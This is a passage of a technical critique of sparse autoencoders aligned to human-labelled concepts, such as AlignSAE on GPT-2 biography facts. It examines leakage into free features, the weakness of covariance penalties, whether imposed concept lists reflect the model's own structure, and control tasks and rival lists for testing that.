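That defence is weaker for an aligned SAE, because the free features already have room for whatever the list omits and the frozen model's accuracy doesn't depend on the SAE. But the test of responding to corrections still applies. Yang and colleagues' swaps used the same slot strength for every person, so their success didn't depend on personal details encoded in the strength. On ordinary questions, the strength could still encode such details. Parisini and colleagues warn that a good response to corrections doesn't rule out leakage, although a poor one is a sure sign of it.

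### How much of the answer an AlignSAE slot holds

AlignSAE's value term trains the slots to leak the answer, and its alignment term barely penalizes this. If the birth city slot activates at 8 for Chicago and 10 for Houston, with the other slots at zero, the alignment loss is 0.0017 and 0.0002 respectively, and the correct slot is the most active in both cases.

Yang and colleagues count this as a strength. They write that the value heads provide a "sufficiency guarantee", meaning each slot predicts the concept's value, not just its label. Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks count the same property as leakage.

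The reported loss suggests that the slots encode little of the answer. After training, the value loss was 3.41, or a typical probability of about 3.3% for the correct first token. A slot that fully encoded the answer would bring the loss close to zero, while guessing evenly among 50 birth cities would give a loss of ln 50 = 3.91. (Versions of the paper differ on the number of cities, and the corrected one lists 50 instead of 8.) A loss of 3.41 also makes it unlikely that the heads were right 91.2% of the time, as an earlier version reported, so that figure probably describes binding.

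The comparison with 3.91 is rough because the loss averages over all six facts. Guessing evenly among the possible answers to each question would give a loss of at most about 4.9. Compared with that, the slots would narrow the candidates by a factor of about four. Yang and colleagues do not report the true baseline, which is lower because many answers share a first token, such as "University". The slots may therefore do little better than a head whose only information is which fact the question concerns.

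One possible explanation is that the activations at layer 6 do not yet contain much about the particular city, since the swap test shows that GPT-2's later layers can look up a different fact after a change at that layer. Weak pressure from the value term is not the explanation, because that term still made up about nine-tenths of the total loss at the end of training.

### What zero covariance permits

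Yang and colleagues say the orthogonality term enforces statistical independence between slots and free features, but zero covariance rules out only a linear relationship. For example, if a slot takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a free feature is equally active at 0 and 2 but inactive at 1, their covariance is zero even though the slot's value determines the feature's.

| | Slot | Free feature | Product |
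|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Birth city, Chicago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birth city, Houston | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, 2/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the slot's value fully determines the free feature's value. The free feature is inactive only on birth-city questions about people from Chicago, so it carries information about the concept.

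An on-off slot doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a free feature equals 1 on every birth-city question, and on other questions equals 0 half the time and 2 half the time. Its average is 1 in both cases, so it has zero covariance with the slot, but a value of 1 still identifies a birth-city question. If every free feature had zero covariance with the slot, a linear probe trained on them in the usual way would have all-zero weights, but a nonlinear probe could still predict the slot.

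In practice, the penalty ended at 0.376, summed over all pairs of slots and free features. Suppose the birth city slot has an activation of 3 on its own questions, which make up a sixth of all questions, and a free feature copies it with an activation of 0.2. If the other slots behave the same way on their own questions, the copy adds about 0.008 to the penalty. The reported total could include about 45 such copies, each of which would identify birth-city questions perfectly. Some of the 0.376 may be sampling noise, since each covariance comes from a batch of only 64 questions.

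Mahinpei and colleagues had already found this weakness in concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between a network's concept dimensions. After whitening, they could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions. They recommend minimising mutual information instead, because it also captures nonlinear dependence. Härle and colleagues list this as a possible extension of Guided SAE.

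### Training the concepts first

Concept-SAE is designed to prevent leakage by training in stages and adding the free tokens last. The concept part is trained before the free tokens exist, so it can't rely on them to encode the concepts. The concept scores are frozen before reconstruction training begins, so that training can't make them carry extra information.

Neither protection is complete. Freezing the scores early resembles the digit experiment, where a finished concept network still leaked information. The free tokens learn whatever the concept part failed to rebuild. If a score and an outline capture a beard's presence and position but not its colour, a free token for grey hair on the chin would also reveal the beard.

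Ding and colleagues inspected some free tokens by eye but did not test whether the free tokens could predict the labelled concepts.

Ding and colleagues also made adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier, and tried to detect them from the entropy of the concept scores, a measure of uncertainty. The AUC was between 0.869 and 0.974. A face with a beard still has a beard after such a change, so its correct labels stay the same, but the scores can be used to detect the change. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores reflect the classifier's internal certainty. By the definition used for bottlenecks, the scores also carry useful information beyond the labels.

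### Deleting the slot and probing what remains

Researchers can test whether the free features carry information about a concept by deleting the concept's slot from the code, training a new probe on the remaining features, and checking whether the probe can still identify the concept on new inputs.

For the biographies, the test would have to delete all six slots, because each question concerns exactly one fact and five inactive slots would give away the sixth. The probe would also have to be tested on unfamiliar people and wording, because with so many free features it could largely memorise the training questions. A linear probe alone would miss the nonlinear dependence that the covariance penalty permits. The choice of nonlinear probe matters too. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their leakage measure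 depended on the classifier, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

The result would be most informative when compared with the same probe's accuracy on an SAE trained without labels. If the two accuracies were equal, alignment would have added a detector for the concept without removing the concept from the other features.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report such a check. Yang and colleagues' Mutual Information Gap compares slots only with one another, so it cannot detect information in the free features. Härle and colleagues came closest with the local score for Guided SAE. After they deleted the slot, the best remaining feature was still right 71% to 72% of the time.

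That score probably underestimates what remained, because it is based on only one feature at a time. Härle and colleagues also kept deleting the best feature until the accuracy of the next one fell to 50%. Even then, many features that are useless individually could identify the concept together. Someone who zeroes a "telephone number" slot to keep private information out of a later analysis would need to know how accurately all the remaining features combined can identify telephone numbers.

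## Imposed and discovered concept sets

Even if an aligned SAE passed every one of these tests, that would not show that GPT-2 itself divides its knowledge into birth cities, employers and the rest of the list. This would be true even if the SAE's birth city slot were active only on birth city questions, worked just as well on new questions, changed GPT-2's answer in the way its name suggests, and leaked nothing.

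But the labels put that division into the SAE, so finding it there is weak evidence about GPT-2. A concept set is imposed if labels put it into the SAE, and discovered if evidence independent of those labels shows that the model is organised that way. A set can be both if researchers happen to impose a division the model already has, or if they use labels to train the network itself, as in Fraser and Wielopolski's colour networks.

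The tempting inference has three premises:

1. The slot is active when the concept is present.
2. This also holds on inputs that were not in the SAE's training data.
3. Raising the slot changes the model's answer to match the concept.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion that the model is organised by this list of concepts, because none of them involves a comparison with a different list.

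The slot is active at the right times largely because of how the SAE was trained. Yang and colleagues trained a version of the biography SAE without the alignment term, which ties each slot to its label. Binding fell from perfect to 0.167, exactly the chance level, and swap success fell from 84.7% to 5.3%. GPT-2 was frozen, so its own accuracy on unseen wordings was 80.9% with either SAE.

Success on new inputs and in a swap test depends on GPT-2. If the slots work on new questions, GPT-2's activations must contain enough information to choose between them. If a swap works, the slot's direction must affect the later layers. But many other lists of concepts could also pass both tests.

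This problem also arises in research that tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the answer always depends on an alignment, a chosen assignment of the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the assignment can use any function. In its experiments, the matched algorithms predicted the effects of interventions almost perfectly, even in networks with random weights.

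That proof does not apply to concept slots, which are much more restricted. A slot applies one linear function and a ReLU to the activations and changes them along one direction. But these restrictions rule out fewer lists than one might expect.

### Five claims of increasing strength

"GPT-2 has a birth city concept" could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence for the six biographical facts |
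|---|---|---|
| People can sort the questions this way | Consistent labels | Complete, since each template concerns one fact |
| GPT-2's activations carry the information | A simple classifier works on new inputs and clearly beats a control | 91.2% on new wordings, but with the same people and no control |
| GPT-2 uses the information | Removing or changing it alters the answers to ordinary questions | 84.7% of swaps succeed, but there is no removal test |
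| GPT-2's own units match the six concepts | Methods that never receive the labels find the same division, and rival lists do worse | None |
| The list is complete | The six concepts account for everything relevant in the activations | None, and the SAE also has 10,000 free features |

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale. The weakest claim is that some decoder can predict a feature's value better than a guess that ignores the activations. The strongest is that an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts results that weren't used to construct it. They stress that evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, researchers may be able to read a feature's value accurately but not identify the direction the network uses for it.

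Completeness also depends on the task. The six relations cover every biography question because the researchers wrote the questions from that list, but they do not cover everything in the activations, which may also reflect a person's name or the question's wording. To test completeness for the task, researchers could rebuild the activations from the slots alone, feed them to GPT-2's later layers and check whether its answers stay the same.

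Yang and colleagues say their slots are evidence that the model encodes information about the concepts in a form that a linear function can read, which is the second claim in the table. They call the one-to-one mapping "a product of the supervised training objective", which need not reflect the model's own structure. But on the next page they write that observing an active slot can verify that the model is using a particular relation. This goes further than their caveat allows, since a slot can respond to information that GPT-2 carries but does not use.

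Härle and colleagues say the labels in Guided SAE enforce the "existence, location, and granularity" of a concept. A toxicity feature exists because they reserved one, at a position they chose in the code. It covers toxicity as a whole, instead of hate speech and profanity separately, because the labels mark toxicity as a single concept. None of these properties can therefore count as a finding about Llama. Researchers can still discover how well the feature detects toxicity in new text and how its direction affects Llama's output.

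### Three concepts that nobody would propose

Suppose someone sorts the six relations into three arbitrary concepts: "birth date or employer", "birth city or major", and "university or work city". An SAE could bind these as cleanly as the original six if the activations for each relation cluster tightly around their mean and the six means are affinely independent. Affine independence means that no mean lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. Six points need only five dimensions for this, and GPT-2's activations have 768.

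If the means are affinely independent, a linear function with an offset can take any chosen value at each of them. Suppose each of the six original slots has a score, before ReLU, of 5 on its own relation and −5 on the other five. Adding the scores of any two slots, plus 5, gives a slot for that pair of relations.

| Question about | Birth date score | Employer score | Sum plus 5 | "Birth date or employer" slot |
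|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Employer | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Any other relation | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The sum of two linear functions is linear, so a single encoder row can compute it. The other two pairs work the same way. AlignSAE's alignment loss would even be slightly lower for the arbitrary list, at 0.013 per question instead of 0.033, because the loss compares the correct slot with two others instead of five.

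The arbitrary slots should also generalise. The original slots identified the right relation for 91.2% of questions with unseen wordings. Suppose the errors were spread evenly over the five wrong slots, and the pair containing the most active slot were taken as the answer. A fifth of the errors would fall on the correct relation's partner and would now count as correct, so accuracy would rise to 93.0%.

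Six relations can be divided into pairs in 15 ways and into groups of any size in 203 ways. Under the two conditions, a linear encoder could bind any of these divisions, so the sensible list's high binding score does not show that it fits GPT-2 better than the other 202.

A single ReLU feature may be unable to separate an arbitrary concept if the group means are not affinely independent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that such a feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can. For example, if four groups lie at the corners of a square, no single feature can be active on two opposite corners and inactive on the other two, because the lines joining each pair cross in the middle. Six groups in 768 dimensions are much less likely to be arranged in a way that prevents separation.

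It is uncertain whether GPT-2's activations meet both conditions. When Yang and colleagues plotted the raw activations in two dimensions, the six relations formed partly overlapping clusters. However, the groups need to be tight only along the directions the slots read, and the perfect binding at layer 6 suggests suitable directions exist.

### A swap test on the arbitrary list

The swap test would be harder for the arbitrary concepts to pass, because it depends on how GPT-2's later layers respond. A slot's decoder column is trained on reconstruction. If the slot for "birth date or employer" is equally active on both kinds of question, its best single direction is the average of what the two relations add to the activations, and the free features can supply the difference. Pushing along that direction would therefore add a half-strength signal for each relation.

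GPT-2 might then output the person's birth date, their employer, or garbled text. At a strength of 1, the original swaps succeeded 54% of the time, so even a weak signal for one relation often works. If either correct answer counted as a success, the arbitrary slot could score well. A stricter test would also push along the difference between the two relations, which leaves the arbitrary slot's activation unchanged. If that changed the output from an employer to a birth date, GPT-2 would be using a distinction that the arbitrary concept leaves out.

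Even a natural broad concept, such as "city of birth or work", would fail that test, because GPT-2 still has to distinguish which city the question is about. To tell a natural pair from an arbitrary one, researchers could train a slot on only one member and check whether it responds to the other. A slot trained to separate birth city questions from those about dates, majors and employers might also respond to work city questions, if GPT-2 represents both cities as places. There is no similar reason for a birth date slot to respond to employer questions.

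A concept list that is too fine could pass the ordinary swap test even if the rules aren't loosened. Suppose a list has one slot for birth city questions that begin with "where" and another for those that contain "what city". GPT-2's activations probably reflect the wording well enough for both slots to bind. Pushing towards either slot should produce the person's correct birth city, since both directions include what the two wordings have in common. Both slots would then have excellent swap scores, even though the later layers might not use the distinction between them.

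A swap test can therefore rule out some lists, but success for one list does not show that the model itself uses those categories. The evidence would be stronger if the six relations did better than coarser, finer and arbitrary lists on the same test.

### Binding before and after grokking

Yang and colleagues use their slots to study how GPT-2 learns the two-step task, which has questions such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" GPT-2 shows grokking, in which accuracy on new questions stays low for a long time while the training loss falls smoothly, then rises sharply. Binding for the first relation rose from 38.4% at epoch 10 (after 10 passes through the training data) to 100% at epoch 40, levelling off before the main jump in accuracy.

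They describe this as a delay between "knowing" and "showing", in which the model first organises the concepts into stable internal features and only later learns to use them consistently on new questions. This is the paper's most ambitious claim about what the slots reveal, because it treats binding as a measure of how GPT-2 represents concepts.

The binding score could rise without any such reorganisation, because it measures how well the slots can sort the activations by label. Each question contains a word or phrase for its relation, so the information is in the input from the start. At epoch 10, binding was already more than seven times the chance level of 5%. It could have risen further because GPT-2 got better at carrying the word "report" to the position where the SAE reads the activations. That would be a real and probably useful change in the model, but it is different from forming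 a concept that covers "report", "works under" and "answers to".

The interpretation of these scores also depends on how the researchers applied the SAE, which the paper does not specify. If they trained a new SAE for each stage of GPT-2's training, the scores indicate how easily a linear encoder could separate the relations at that stage. If they trained one SAE on the finished model and applied it to earlier versions, the early scores could be low only because the relevant directions changed later in training. A new probe trained on the epoch 10 activations might then have scored much higher than 38.4%.

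The paper also gives two accounts of the timing. It places clean binding after grokking, when scattered evidence has become concentrated in single slots. But if binding levelled off before accuracy jumped, the jump cannot have caused it. The delay fits better with the simpler explanation that a readable relation is necessary but not sufficient for answering new questions.

Repeating the measurement with the 20 relations grouped into 10 arbitrary pairs would help to show whether the curve depends on the researchers' list. If the pairs bound to slots on the same schedule as the individual relations, the curve would reflect how separable the relations had become, regardless of the list. Swap tests at each stage would show when the slots' directions began to affect the answers. The finished model failed most swap tests, so much of what lets it use the relations may lie outside the slots. On the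 existing evidence, the labels became easier to decode before GPT-2 answered new questions well, but we don't know whether concepts formed at that point.

### Training without labels also imposes assumptions

Defenders of alignment could reply that ordinary SAEs do not simply discover a model's concepts either. Their design rests on the assumptions that each feature is a direction and that few features are active at once, and their results depend on choices unrelated to the model.

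The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed, which sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Härle and colleagues cite this result as a reason for using labels.

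Researchers also choose how many features an SAE has. Leask and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, tested whether features are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. When they added features from a larger SAE that had no close match in a smaller one, the smaller SAE's error fell by about 10%, so the smaller set was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. With about four of its features active at a time, the second SAE explained 55% of the variation in those directions, which suggests that many of the original features combine simpler ones.

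The choice between a ReLU and a TopK SAE also affects which concepts a single feature can represent, even before training. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, whereas the region where a TopK feature is active can consist of several separate pieces, because the feature is active only when its value is among the k largest. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes this difference, citing Hindupur and colleagues.

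Good interpretability scores also do not establish that an SAE has discovered anything. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which some SAEs kept their random initial directions, or stayed close to them, while their other weights were trained as usual. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On one test of editing a model's facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Other tests do show a difference. In Makelov and colleagues' test on sentences about people such as Anna and Tom, an SAE with random directions did much worse.

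This reply is right that the absence of labels does not guarantee discovery, but the seed results are less damaging than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either in almost all of the other SAEs or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

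Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did much less harm to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely those are active. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE, so the SAEs apparently captured the same information but divided it into different features.

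If 96 SAEs trained without labels all contained a birth city feature, their agreement would be evidence of discovery because no label had specified that feature. Ninety-six AlignSAEs would also agree, but they would all have been trained with the same labels. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence of discovery only for features that the labels did not determine.

Even agreement between unlabelled SAEs is limited as evidence, because they share the assumptions built into their training. If the sparsity penalty favours absorption, every seed might produce a "female names" feature that ignores "Lily". Training methods can also increase agreement directly. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which is not about alignment to human concepts, ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder column so that their product is always 1. This made SAEs with different seeds more alike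 without any change to the models they were trained on.

### When discovery is unnecessary

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a concept set is imposed. Someone who wants to detect telephone numbers in Llama's activations already knows what to look for. The detector has to work on new text, which requires only that the activations carry the information. Labels help with this task. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 named concepts in which simple detectors trained on labels did better than features from SAEs trained without them.

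A detector's output alone doesn't show what the model is doing. Yang and colleagues suggest using slots to audit which knowledge a model accesses. Such an audit would also need evidence that later layers used the information, and it would need to cover routes that bypass the slot. A detector used only to flag conversations about birth cities doesn't need to meet these requirements.

Imposing a concept set can also test it. Scientists often specify categories first and then check whether they fit, and a list written in advance at least cannot be adjusted to suit the results. A list can fail AlignSAE's tests. Binding was only 0.238 at layer 0, and most swaps in the two-step task failed.

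However, a test supports a list only if rival lists would do worse on it. The arbitrary pairs would probably also fail to bind at layer 0 and succeed at layer 6. If so, AlignSAE's results show a difference between the layers, but not which list fits GPT-2 best.

### Control tasks

The simplest check on a labelled slot is to shuffle the labels and retrain it. If the slot did nearly as well with shuffled labels, its success with the real ones would come from the encoder's flexibility. But shuffling the labels question by question would make the check too easy to pass, because a linear encoder with 769 parameters per slot would almost certainly fail to fit random labels on 12,000 questions. Both the real labels and the arbitrary pairs would then look good by comparison.

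A better control keeps some of the structure of the real task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

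| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The two layer 1 probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer memorises random tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones. (The 65.2 for layer 2 is derived from the other two figures.) Layer 1 looks slightly better than layer 2 on accuracy but clearly worse on selectivity. Comparisons of binding between GPT-2's layers could also depend on which measure is used.

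A control for the biography SAE could use question templates in place of words. The training set has two templates for each of six relations, 12 in all. The control would pair these 12 at random, so that "When was she born?" and "Which college did she attend?" might share a slot, and then test the slots on new people. Only one of the 10,395 possible pairings groups the templates by relation. If most random pairings bound nearly as well as that one, the slots could be detecting individual templates rather than relations.

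High accuracy on a control task may also mean that the model's activations contain the information needed to predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels don't rule this out, and reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on a similar random-tag task. ELMo's activations do reflect which word they represent, and GPT-2's probably reflect the template, so a slot for a random pairing might be reading real information. The conclusion about discovery would still be much the same, because an encoder that can read random pairings just as easily gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

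The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. High selectivity supports the claim that the model carries the information, but stronger claims need other evidence. The concept "birth date or employer" could also have high selectivity compared with random labels, because both relations are readable from the activations.

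The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls to test probes trained to predict which of a model's intermediate states would help it recover the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among them. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other (guessing scores 0.5), so they were detecting more than position.

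The equivalent control for AlignSAE, shuffling labels among questions that share a template, would change nothing because those questions also share a label. With the biography data, only new wordings can separate a response to the relation from a response to the wording. Guided SAE's toxicity data would suit this control better, because toxic and harmless texts can share a topic or a length.

Controls for superficial cues can change a result completely. Shi and colleagues describe a study of SAEs on a chess-playing model, in which features from layer 1 seemed to reconstruct the position of the pieces with a score of 0.52. When the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on a version of the model with random weights scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because this depends partly on the number of moves played. A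 GPT-2 with random weights would be a useful comparison for concept slots.

### Rival lists and independent evidence

Yang and colleagues did not test shuffled labels or an alternative list of concepts. Makelov and colleagues ran the closest existing test, comparing their own attributes with alternatives. They used averages of activations instead of an aligned SAE, but the same comparison would work for concept slots.

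For the biographies, rival lists could include arbitrary pairs, natural pairs such as the two cities, and a finer list with one concept per wording. Researchers would compare binding on new wordings, reconstruction error and swap success, adjusting for the number of slots. They could also compare how many labelled examples each list needs. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training data reduced memorisation more than it harmed part-of-speech accuracy, so a list that fits the model's own structure may need fewer.

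Tests on behaviour that the labels did not cover would provide more independent evidence. Yang and colleagues ran one small test of this kind, steering GPT-2's continuations of openings such as "Once upon a time". A language model rated the steering's success at 3.9 out of 5 on average. These openings were not questions and had no concept labels, so the slots' directions have an effect beyond the task used to train them. But a push towards "birth date or employer" might also have produced a date or a company.

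With a larger model, researchers could run a better version of this experiment. They could train a birth city slot on direct questions, then remove its direction while the model decides whether two people came from the same place or which of them is likelier to speak Portuguese. If birth city is one of the model's own units, removal should impair all the tasks that depend on it and not affect others, such as questions about employers. Researchers should record these predictions beforehand and repeat the removals for rival concepts.

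The remaining check is whether an SAE trained without labels finds the same concepts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows how to check this for images. It trains an SAE without the labels for known categories, such as "person" and "toilet", and then looks for the single feature that best predicts each category. One of its measures is the share of categories whose best feature reaches a set precision. Its SAE rediscovered more of these categories than older unsupervised methods did.

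This could separate sensible concepts from arbitrary ones in the biographies. Suppose an unlabelled SAE had one perfect feature for birth date and another for employer. The best feature for "birth date" would have an F1 score of 1. For "birth date or employer", either feature would give no false positives but miss half the cases, for an F1 score of 0.67. Researchers could repeat this over many seeds and use Gerasimov and colleagues' rule to count how often a feature with nearly the same direction as the slot appeared.

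Failure to find a match would be harder to interpret than success, because an ordinary SAE can split or absorb a concept that the model uses. The biography data would also be a poor test in their present form, because the SAE has nearly as many features as training vectors.

This check creates a tension in how Yang and colleagues present their results. They use the ordinary SAE's score of 0.000 on the Mutual Information Gap to show how much labels improve the SAE. If that score reliably measured whether a feature matches a concept, it would also mean that training without labels produced no trace of the six-part division. A larger improvement from labels therefore leaves the ordinary SAE offering less support for the claim that the division was GPT-2's own.
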